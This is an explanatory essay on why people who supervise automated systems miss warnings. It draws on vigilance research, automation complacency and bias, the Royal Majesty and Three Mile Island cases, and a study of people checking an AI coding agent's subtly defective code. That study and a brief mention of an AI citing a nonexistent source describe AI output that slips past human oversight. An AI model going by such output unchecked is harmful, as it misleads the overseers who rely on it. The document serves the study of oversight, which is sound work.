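# Why people who supervise automated systems miss or discount warnings

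## How people supervise automated systems and report trouble

Water plants, airliners and power grids run largely by themselves, while people watch the automation and step in when it fails. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The person who does it is the operator, whatever their job title. Operators usually see lights, readings, scores and alarms rather than the system itself. They decide which of these deserve a closer look and what to report to their superiors, who see even less of the system.

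Most research on the subject comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Sociologists and management researchers have also studied how organisations handle bad news. Researchers in both areas want to know why a warning somewhere in a system so often leads to no action.

### Why so many people now watch machines

Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes how computers changed the operator's job. At first operators controlled the process by hand. Later they worked through displays and controls, and then through computers that tidied up the information and carried out simple sequences. Machines then became able to sense and correct their own errors for short periods, and later to do so at a distance, until one person could supervise several processes at once. Radar and sonar crews in the Second World War already spent whole watches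 looking for faint signals in noise, and control rooms brought similar work to factories and power stations. Hospitals adopted what *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* calls track-and-trigger tools, which standardise the checking of heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs and prompt staff to call for help when a reading is abnormal. Most recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Legislation has added to the demand for supervisors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

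*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which researchers still treat as a starting point, argues that people remain in automated systems because some tasks cost too much to automate and because the public will not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge. It also points out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. The operator nearly always still has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

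### One warning, five stages

In an invented example, one operator watches a small water treatment works from eleven at night until seven in the morning. The works has two parallel lines, each with a pump that injects chlorine, an analyser that measures how much chlorine remains in the water, and a controller that adjusts the pump's speed to hold the reading at 1.0 milligram per litre. An alarm should sound if the reading on either line falls below 0.5. A warning about a bad pump helps only if all five of these stages happen: a fault occurs, an indicator or alarm shows it, the operator notices, the operator escalates, and someone with authority acts.

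**A fault occurs.** The diaphragm in one pump wears thin, and each stroke delivers less chlorine. Nobody can tell, because the controller compensates by running the pump faster. The reading stays on target for days, until the pump reaches its top speed. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to also detect unusual changes (here, a pump that runs faster every night) and to make their own failures obvious.

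**An indicator or alarm shows it.** At two in the morning, the chlorine on the faulty line drops to 0.4. What appears on the screen depends on choices somebody made years earlier. A summary indicator is a light, score, average or pass mark that stands in for the state of a system too complex to inspect directly. Suppose the overview page has a single chlorine tile whose colour depends on the average of the two lines. The other line is at 1.0, so the average is 0.7 and the tile stays green.

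The separate alarm for the faulty line does sound if the analyser works and nobody has changed the limit. "Alarm" has a stricter meaning in industry than in ordinary speech. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), training slides from an engineering company that sells alarm services, gives the definition in the international standard IEC 62682: an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The industry guide EEMUA 191 uses nearly the same words but omits the response. Under the IEC definition, a message such as "pump stopped" during normal running is not an alarm. Plants have accumulated such messages anyway, which ABB attributes to how easy they have become to add. Each alarm on the wall panels of the 1970s and earlier took up space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it, whereas adding one to a modern screen takes a click.

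**The operator notices.** The operator has to hear the alarm and grasp that it means something. But this alarm sounded four times last week because of dirt on the analyser, and the tile is green. The operator also has a delivery to book in and a log to fill out, and Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. The operator silences the alarm, meaning to look into it later.

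**The operator escalates.** Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop or change the system. The operator can clean an analyser but is not allowed to shut a line, because that would cut water pressure in part of the town. At half past two, still uneasy, the operator has to decide whether to wake the duty manager over one reading that the overview page seems to contradict.

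In *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, Ede, Petrinic and colleagues (2021) reviewed 24 qualitative studies of how ward staff call for help when a patient deteriorates. In eight of them, staff could make their case more easily with numbers such as an Early Warning Score, a points total based on vital signs, especially when the caller and listener did not know each other. Staff found it harder to make the case for a patient who worried them but whose score had not reached the threshold. The water operator who suspects a problem while the tile is green faces much the same difficulty.

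Hospital staff do not always call for help, even when the criteria for calling are clear. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* reports that in earlier studies, staff did not call the emergency team for between 30% and 78% of patients who met the criteria, and that when they did call, the delay averaged 16 hours. A range that wide probably reflects differences between hospitals and study methods as much as the behavior of nurses. Failures also occur before the decision to call. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* distinguishes failures to detect abnormal signs, to record them and to act on them. Staff also need permission to call, but in *Pediatric in-hospital life-threatening emergencies and cardiac arrest in France*, a survey of hospitals about emergencies in children, only 89 of 181 followed the recommendation to empower all staff to call for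 help.

**Someone with authority acts.** Gaube and colleagues say a person can intervene usefully only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. They warn that oversight without control makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing so. Bainbridge worried about understanding, because a supervisor who has not been practising is no better prepared to take over than the operator. When the operator calls, the manager asks what the overview page shows, hears that it is green, and suggests keeping an eye on things until the day shift, so the town is still drinking under-treated water even though the warning has reached the right person.

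Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an alarm system and the operator who responds to it as one piece of safety equipment. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm function that a site counts as protection against a major accident must include the sensor, the device that sounds or lights up, the operator's response, and the valves or switches through which that response takes effect. Engineers rate the whole function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. One divided by that probability gives the risk reduction factor, so a function that fails one time in ten cuts the risk tenfold. HSE applies more demanding standards to alarm functions that cut risk by more than a factor of ten.

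A risk reduction factor of 10 is hard to reach. If each of the four steps after the fault independently works 95% of the time, the whole chain works 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. It fails nearly one time in five, which gives a factor of a little over 5. To reach 10, each step would have to work about 97.4% of the time. Real steps are not independent. The green tile that slowed the operator also reassured the manager, so a single bad display can weaken several steps at once.

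### Matching trust to reliability

Much of what happened that night depended on how far two people trusted their equipment. Trust is the operator's belief that the system will perform, while reliance is acting on its output without checking. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the system, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect it. Someone who distrusts the green tile may still rely on it at two in the morning because they have no time to do anything else.

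Lee and See argue that trust should match what the automation can actually do, and they call the closeness of that match calibration. Operators overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. Beyond a good match on average, Lee and See want trust to change when capability changes, which they call resolution. If an analyser's accuracy drops from 99% to 70% and the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity can trust one analyser and doubt an identical one. High temporal specificity would mean doubting an analyser after heavy rain, when it tends to clog, and trusting it again once it is clean.

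Too much or too little trust in automation can reinforce itself. Operators learn about automation largely by using it, so they have little chance to regain trust in a system they distrust and leave unused. They check a highly trusted system less often, and their trust in it may keep growing despite occasional faults. Trust is also slow to adjust when a system's performance changes. In work by Lee and Moray that the review describes, the effect of a fault on trust faded exponentially. The effect remaining after a time *t* was proportional to *e*^(−*t*/τ), where the time constant τ measures how slowly a person's trust adjusts. Their equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. An operator with a long time constant keeps doubting an analyser after it has been repaired and keeps trusting one that has begun to fail.

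Lee and See found no single level of reliability above which people trusted a system properly. Different studies put the point at which trust drops sharply at 90%, 70% and 60% reliability. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size. A small error with erratic results reduced trust more than a large constant one, which people could learn to work around.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. That means showing operators how the automation has performed and in what conditions, revealing intermediate results, and training people on its expected reliability. They accept that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if operators can understand it. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how trust develops in groups who share responsibility for automation, where each person must also judge whether a colleague's trust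 is sound. This gap matters for escalation, as when the duty manager had to make that kind of judgement over the phone.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people rely on automation wrongly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real problem is. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation and makes both misuse and disuse more likely. Bainbridge had made a similar complaint about the operator's role.

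The night operator made both errors within a few minutes, trusting the system too much when accepting the tile (misuse) and too little when dismissing the alarm (disuse). Telling such an operator to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

### Five explanations and three disputes

Researchers give five main explanations for why operators miss or discount warnings. One is that reliable automation makes people stop checking, and the remedy is to keep operators involved and in practice. Another is that summary indicators mislead the people who read them. In the case of the green tile, a separate reading for each line would have helped, but closer attention would not have. A third is that ignoring an alarm is reasonable when most alarms are false. If so, the plant needs fewer and better alarms, and lectures on vigilance will not help.

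The other two explanations go beyond the individual. One is that organisations may come to accept anomalies as normal, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. If the works has run with a fast pump and a dirty analyser for a year, someone from outside the team may have to hold it to its original standard. The other is that people notice a fault but say nothing, or report it and are not believed. This calls for protecting people who report faults and requiring managers to answer them.

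These explanations can all apply to the same incident, but a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A manager who blames inattention may add another alarm to keep the operator alert. If the problem was too many false alarms, the new alarm makes it worse.

How much any of these remedies can achieve depends on three disputed questions. The first is whether the people involved could have recognised the warnings at the time. People who know the outcome of an event tend to judge it more predictable than it was, an error known as hindsight bias, and a signal that looks obvious in an inquiry may have been one of hundreds at the time. The second is whether requiring a human to approve each automated action adds protection, or whether that person soon approves everything because almost every request is harmless. The third concerns reporting channels and legal protection for those who use them.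 Both make it easier to raise a concern, but it is less clear how often anyone with authority then acts on it.

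## The view that reliable automation makes people stop checking

One explanation is that people miss warnings because human attention is limited. On this view, even a conscientious person can't keep a close watch on a machine that almost never fails, and the longer it runs well, the less able they are to step in. If so, telling the night operator at the water works to concentrate harder would achieve very little.

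### How detection falls during a watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the problem, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He replaced the radar with a blank clock face, which was easier to control in a laboratory. Its single hand jerked forward every second, and the watcher had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. These double jumps came 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, for two hours.

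In Mackworth's clock test, watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, according to his *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Their performance then levelled off, with about 28% missed in the last half hour. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Other laboratories soon found similar declines, and people also responded more slowly as a watch went on, according to *The vigilance decrement*. Even highly motivated people struggled to complete the clock test without mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

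A detection rate on its own cannot explain why people miss more. Someone two hours into a watch may see less, or may see just as much but have become less willing to press the key for a doubtful jump. *Beyond detection rate* recommends signal detection theory, which separates these possibilities by counting false reports as well as hits. If *H* is the share of real signals that a watcher reports and *F* is the share of harmless moments that the watcher wrongly reports, then sensitivity is

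*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a watcher starts with 84% hits and 5% false reports, which gives a *d′* of 2.64. If hits fall to 74% and false reports stay at 5%, *d′* drops to 2.29, so the watcher really is seeing less. But if false reports also fall, to 2.3%, *d′* is still 2.64. That watcher sees as well as before and has only become more cautious. A rest might help the first watcher, while the second probably needs to hear that a false report costs little.

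Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's clock results, since his watchers still caught more than seven in ten double jumps at the end of two hours. But they had a signal every two or three minutes, whereas a plant operator may wait months for a pump to fail. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how well an operator would do, by an unknown amount. Bainbridge also pointed out that somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

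### Losing the practice needed to take over

Bainbridge argued that automation also removes the practice operators need to take over from the machine. An experienced operator can move a reading smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects, and sends the reading swinging above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a year may handle the controls like a novice. At the water works, where a change in the pump takes a while to reach the analyser, an operator dosing chlorine by hand could set the reading swinging and not know whether the pump or their own correction caused it.

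Operators' knowledge of a plant also fades when they rarely control it. People learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. To take over, they also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

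Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) raises a problem that would remain even if the operator were alert and well practised. A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more into account. The person supervising it therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the person and the computer disagree.

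Operators seem to have felt the loss of practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or time on a simulator where that was impossible. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

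Later studies support the general pattern. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens describes automation by its degree, meaning how much of a job it takes over (filtering information, diagnosing, choosing an action, carrying it out) and how aggressively it does so. A warning light has a low degree of automation and an autopilot a high one. In a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, a higher degree of automation helped people more when it worked and hurt them more when it failed. People also understood less of what was going on at higher degrees, even when the automation worked.

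### Experiments on complacency and bias

Researchers use two terms for errors people make when they rely on automated systems. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem it fails to flag, when other available evidence shows the error. Some researchers object to the term "complacency" because checking a reliable system less can be the best use of an operator's time.

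*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known test of complacency. Participants worked on a simplified flight task at a computer. They kept a cursor on a target with a joystick, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to spot it. For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

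People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The variable system handled about 72% of faults on average, which is between the two constant levels, so a difference in overall reliability cannot easily explain the result. Consistency seems to have made people check less. The effect took about 20 minutes to appear. When the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks, people had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

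That last result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since people with one dull task got worse on the clock test but people with one task did very well here. The gauge watchers had more to look at, and the failures were easier to see than a slightly longer jump of a clock hand. The two experiments probably involve different problems. On the clock test, people lose track of a faint signal that they are trying to see, while in the gauge experiment they turn to something more pressing because the automation appears to be working.

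*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on automation bias in which students flew a simulated flight with gauges they knew were always right. Some students also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect. When the gauges plainly showed an event that the computer did not announce, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The researchers called these misses errors of omission. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, which the researchers called errors of commission.

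The experiment is persuasive because of its comparison group. Everyone had the same accurate gauges, and the students without help read them almost perfectly, so the students with help could have too. Having a good but imperfect assistant made students worse at the cases it got wrong. The experiment does not show that they were worse off overall, since an assistant that is nearly always right may prevent more errors elsewhere than it causes. It also tested students in a simulator, who have less to lose than pilots.

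Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. In their model, an operator's tendency to be complacent depends on the system (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much it does) and on the person (including how far they trust automation in general). Whether that tendency changes behaviour depends on the situation. When other tasks compete for attention, operators shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. They may then stop looking at the raw data, or look at it without taking it in. Because the automation is usually right, this usually has no bad consequences, which strengthens the tendency, while a failure that the operator notices weakens it.

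The model attributes both kinds of error to the same cause. An operator who has stopped reading the gauges will miss an event that the computer does not signal and will also fail to notice that its advice is wrong. Some people, however, follow bad advice after looking at every relevant reading. Parasuraman and Manzey treat this too as a lapse of attention, comparable to a driver who looks straight at a cyclist and pulls out anyway. But the person could equally have noticed the conflict and chosen to follow the computer. An observer who records only where people look cannot easily tell which happened.

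Their review also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected experts too, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. This is the best evidence that the problem lies in how attention works rather than in laziness or inexperience. It also suggests that Bainbridge's remedy is incomplete, since practice may preserve operators' ability to take over without making them more likely to notice when they need to.

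### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a sandbank about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles away, in the normal shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes in unusual detail how experienced people failed to notice that their automation had gone wrong.

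The ship left its berth just after noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment beforehand and found it in perfect order, and it probably was. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose at its connector. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only speed and compass heading, so it ignores sideways drift. The receiver gave a series of faint chirps lasting one second in total, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters to show that it had no satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

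The autopilot went on steering by the receiver's positions. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark because it expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a position that stopped changing. To detect bad position data, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed measurement, so they agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted, and the alarm stayed silent. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot for the rest of the voyage.

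The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. They copied the numbers as mechanically as the log-keepers Bainbridge described. The small screen they copied from also displayed "DR", but every officer testified that he had not seen it. They knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, when the GPS signal briefly dropped out. On those occasions the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded too, and the NTSB thought that the crew had come to rely on the alarm instead of the display it was supposed to back up.

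The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which was working and would have revealed the error. The second officer regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at five and six o'clock on the last evening and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The crew normally set the shallow-water alarm to sound at three metres under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At three metres, it might have alerted the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

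At about 6:45 that evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar roughly when and where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, and because the map display showed the ship on course, he saw no need to confirm what it was. When the captain telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said they had passed it. He did not mention that he had seen it only on radar, and the captain did not ask.

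The second officer took over at eight and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which was too short to show Nantucket. At about half past eight a lookout reported a yellow light. Soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. These were on radio towers on the island, and crews in the shipping lanes would not normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but twice told the captain that he had. He later said that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps not picked up the buoy. Shortly after ten, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship hit the sandbank at 10.25.

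The accident involved two kinds of failure, and complacency accounts for only part of the first, which was that for some 34 hours nobody discovered that the GPS had lost its satellites. The equipment had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB suggested that the officers might have concluded from this record that they no longer needed a second source. But the receiver gave only a faint, brief warning in another room, and the console gave none, so even an officer who watched the console constantly would not have learned of the problem from it.

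The second failure fits automation bias much better. In the last two hours, a buoy was missing and the lookouts reported strange lights and then discoloured water, but the second officer trusted the map display over all of these warnings. The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The lookouts, who had no map to consult and little else to do, noticed the important signs. This is roughly what one would expect from the 1993 experiment, although one ship is weak evidence for it.

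In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that the navigator might lose interest in overseeing the system if it worked faultlessly.

### Checking the work of a coding agent

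Much of the evidence so far concerns dials and displays that change slowly. A person who uses an AI agent to write software instead receives a finished piece of work and decides whether it is good enough. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described checking less once a system seemed to be doing well, and some did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

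The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks, in two rounds of three, using a coding agent to write one function per task. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another, and failed visibly on the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. Before they could hand over a function, it had to pass an automatic check whose contents they could not see. Code with a silent defect passed this check, while code that failed visibly did not. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

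In one task, the function had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who caught a defect were hardly more confident than people who missed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, but only when compared with their usual ratings. A manager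 would therefore learn little by asking people whether they are sure, and might do better to ask what they tested.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each attempt went wrong, and their breakdown bears directly on whether people stop checking:

| What happened in the 43 missed cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
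| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six of the 43 had simply stopped checking. Most of the others did something that felt like checking but could not have exposed the problem. Some asked the agent to check its own work, so the agent both did the task and judged the result. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. The researchers conclude that leaving final approval to the user does not ensure meaningful oversight, because a user can try to find a defect and still miss it.

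Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may be enough to undo this, which would fit the feedback loops in Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

This result is limited evidence. The 11 cases came from six people, and for them the silent defect was always the last task in the round, so tiredness may have contributed. Tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 9 of 12 silent defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in a task about overlapping class times. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but such an adjustment is of limited use with so few cases. Participants also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that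 came before a round's visible failure. Compared with that, 12 of 24 is a modest improvement, and the surprising figure is the 1 of 11. The experiment is better evidence that people miss silent defects while feeling confident than of how long a visible failure keeps them alert.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, in 91% of cases compared with about 92% in the first round, but they recognised the defect more often. Some of the improvement may be due to practice and some to suspicion, as one participant guessed that the questions contained traps. Programmers at work rarely learn so quickly what they missed. The study also differed from their work in using short tasks and planted defects, and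 one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low.

### What might keep people checking

Bainbridge considered it a mistake to relieve operators' boredom by increasing the number of faults in a live system, because operators who often see a computer fail will stop trusting it. Wickens would put the failures into training instead. An operator who has never seen a system fail may not believe that it can, and Wickens argues that people remember this lesson longer when they experience a failure than when they are told about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the idea in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Participants who had experienced failures in training later checked more of the relevant data, but some participants still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis.

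Wickens is more hopeful about transparency, which means showing people how the automation works, how sure it is and what data it is using. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, of which 12 found that transparency reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found that it made matters worse. But making information available is not always enough. The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed its true state in small letters that nobody read, and every participant in the coding experiment could see all of the agent's code. Wickens advises keeping such displays simple, since a complicated one adds to the workload that distracts people.

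The remaining option is to automate less, for example by having a computer diagnose a fault and letting a person choose what to do about it. Wickens expects this to make failures less damaging, but also to give up some of the benefit of automation when nothing fails.

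## The view that summary indicators mislead the people who read them

The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted a map display that was wrong, and investigators partly blamed them for trusting it. Another explanation puts more of the blame on the display, because it makes sense for an operator to carry on when the readings designers provide indicate a healthy system.

### Why it can be reasonable to trust a bad indicator

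An indicator helps an operator find a fault only if its reading depends on whether the fault is present. Suppose a light is meant to go out when a valve shuts. If the light is wired to a sensor on the valve, it might go out in 99% of cases where the valve shuts and in 5% of cases where the valve sticks open. Seeing the light go out should cut the operator's odds that the valve is stuck open by a factor of about 20 (0.99 divided by 0.05). If the light is instead wired to the electrical signal sent to shut the valve, it might go out in 99% of cases whether or not the valve shuts. The ratio is then 1, and the light gives no information about whether the valve is stuck.

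Operators cannot tell these two lights apart by watching them, because the valve nearly always moves as commanded and both lights then behave the same way. After years of experience with either light, an operator will come to trust it. Lee and See's advice to match trust to capability is hard to follow here, because the operator sees no evidence of the difference until the valve sticks.

A light that reports a command instead of a state is one way for an indicator to mislead. Another is to average away the case that matters, as the green tile at the water works did. An average can even improve while the worst failures become more common. Suppose a water company has 1,000 sites, each supposed to keep chlorine at 1.0 milligram per litre, and judges its control software by the average error across all of them. It replaces the old software with a new version:

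| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Error at an ordinary site (mg per litre) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sites with no chlorine at all (error of 1.0) | 1 | 5 |
| Average error across 1,000 sites (mg per litre) | 0.101 | 0.055 |

The average error has fallen by nearly half, but five times as many sites are sending out untreated water. If *p* is the share of sites that fail completely and *e* is the error at the rest, the average is (1 − *p*)*e* + *p*. With *e* at 0.05, as many as 53 sites could fail before the average was worse than under the old software. A manager who saw only the average would have good reason to approve the change. A count of sites below the safe limit would have exposed the problem, but somebody has to think of the right count beforehand, and the company adopted an average because nobody can read 1,000 gauges.

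An indicator can also lose its meaning when people start to aim at it. If the company pays its engineers a bonus for a low average error, they may spend their time fine-tuning sites that already work, or list a failed site as "under maintenance" so that it drops out of the figures. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to steer policy. People usually state it more generally, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The average in the table was accurate but incomplete, whereas under Goodhart's law, trying to improve a number weakens its connection with what it is supposed to measure.

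### The first hours at Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down, but the fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. Thirteen seconds into the incident, the pressure had fallen far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity in the first 100 minutes.

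The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the light for this valve showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The crew took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and spent the next two hours trying to explain the plant's behaviour on that assumption.

Their second mistake came from a water-level reading. The crew judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank with steam at the top that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and they took a high level to mean plenty of water. Operators had also learned not to let the tank fill completely ("going solid"), because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and added roughly 1,000 gallons a minute, and the level kept rising. Edward Frederick, one of the two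 control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the commission that the rising level had made the pumps' flow seem excessive.

By five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor was turning to steam. The steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising even as the system lost water. The crew responded by draining more water. George Kunder, a technical manager who arrived at about a quarter to five, had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low, because the two had always moved together before.

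According to the commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not cut back the emergency pumps. The level reading therefore did more harm than the famous light. It also does not fit neatly among the faults described above, because the instrument correctly measured the level in one tank, and in normal running that level was a good guide to the water in the whole system. The leak and the boiling broke that connection. Goodhart's law does not explain the failure, because the connection did not break as a result of the crew using the reading to control the plant.

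A display could have corrected the mistake. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island pointed out that the panel showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water separately, but nothing showed directly that together they meant the water was boiling. An operator had to work this out from the two readings while everything else seemed to indicate too much water.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the minor ones. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later said that the panel gave them no useful information and that he would have liked to throw it away. The crew inferred little from the alarms except that the reactor and turbine had shut down, which they already knew. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed once. Some important indicators were on the back of the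 control panel, and several instruments went off their scales because they were not designed to follow an accident. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident the year before, without result.

Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the crew's actions turned a minor incident into a serious one, but thought this explained little, given the flaws in the control room and the training, and the confusing written procedures. It judged the control room seriously deficient in an accident, though perhaps adequate for normal operation, and thought a few fairly cheap improvements would have made a significant difference. Because the commission found fault with so much besides the display, the accident cannot show how the crew would have done with a better display. A well-trained crew might have recognised falling pressure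 as a sign of a leak despite the light.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

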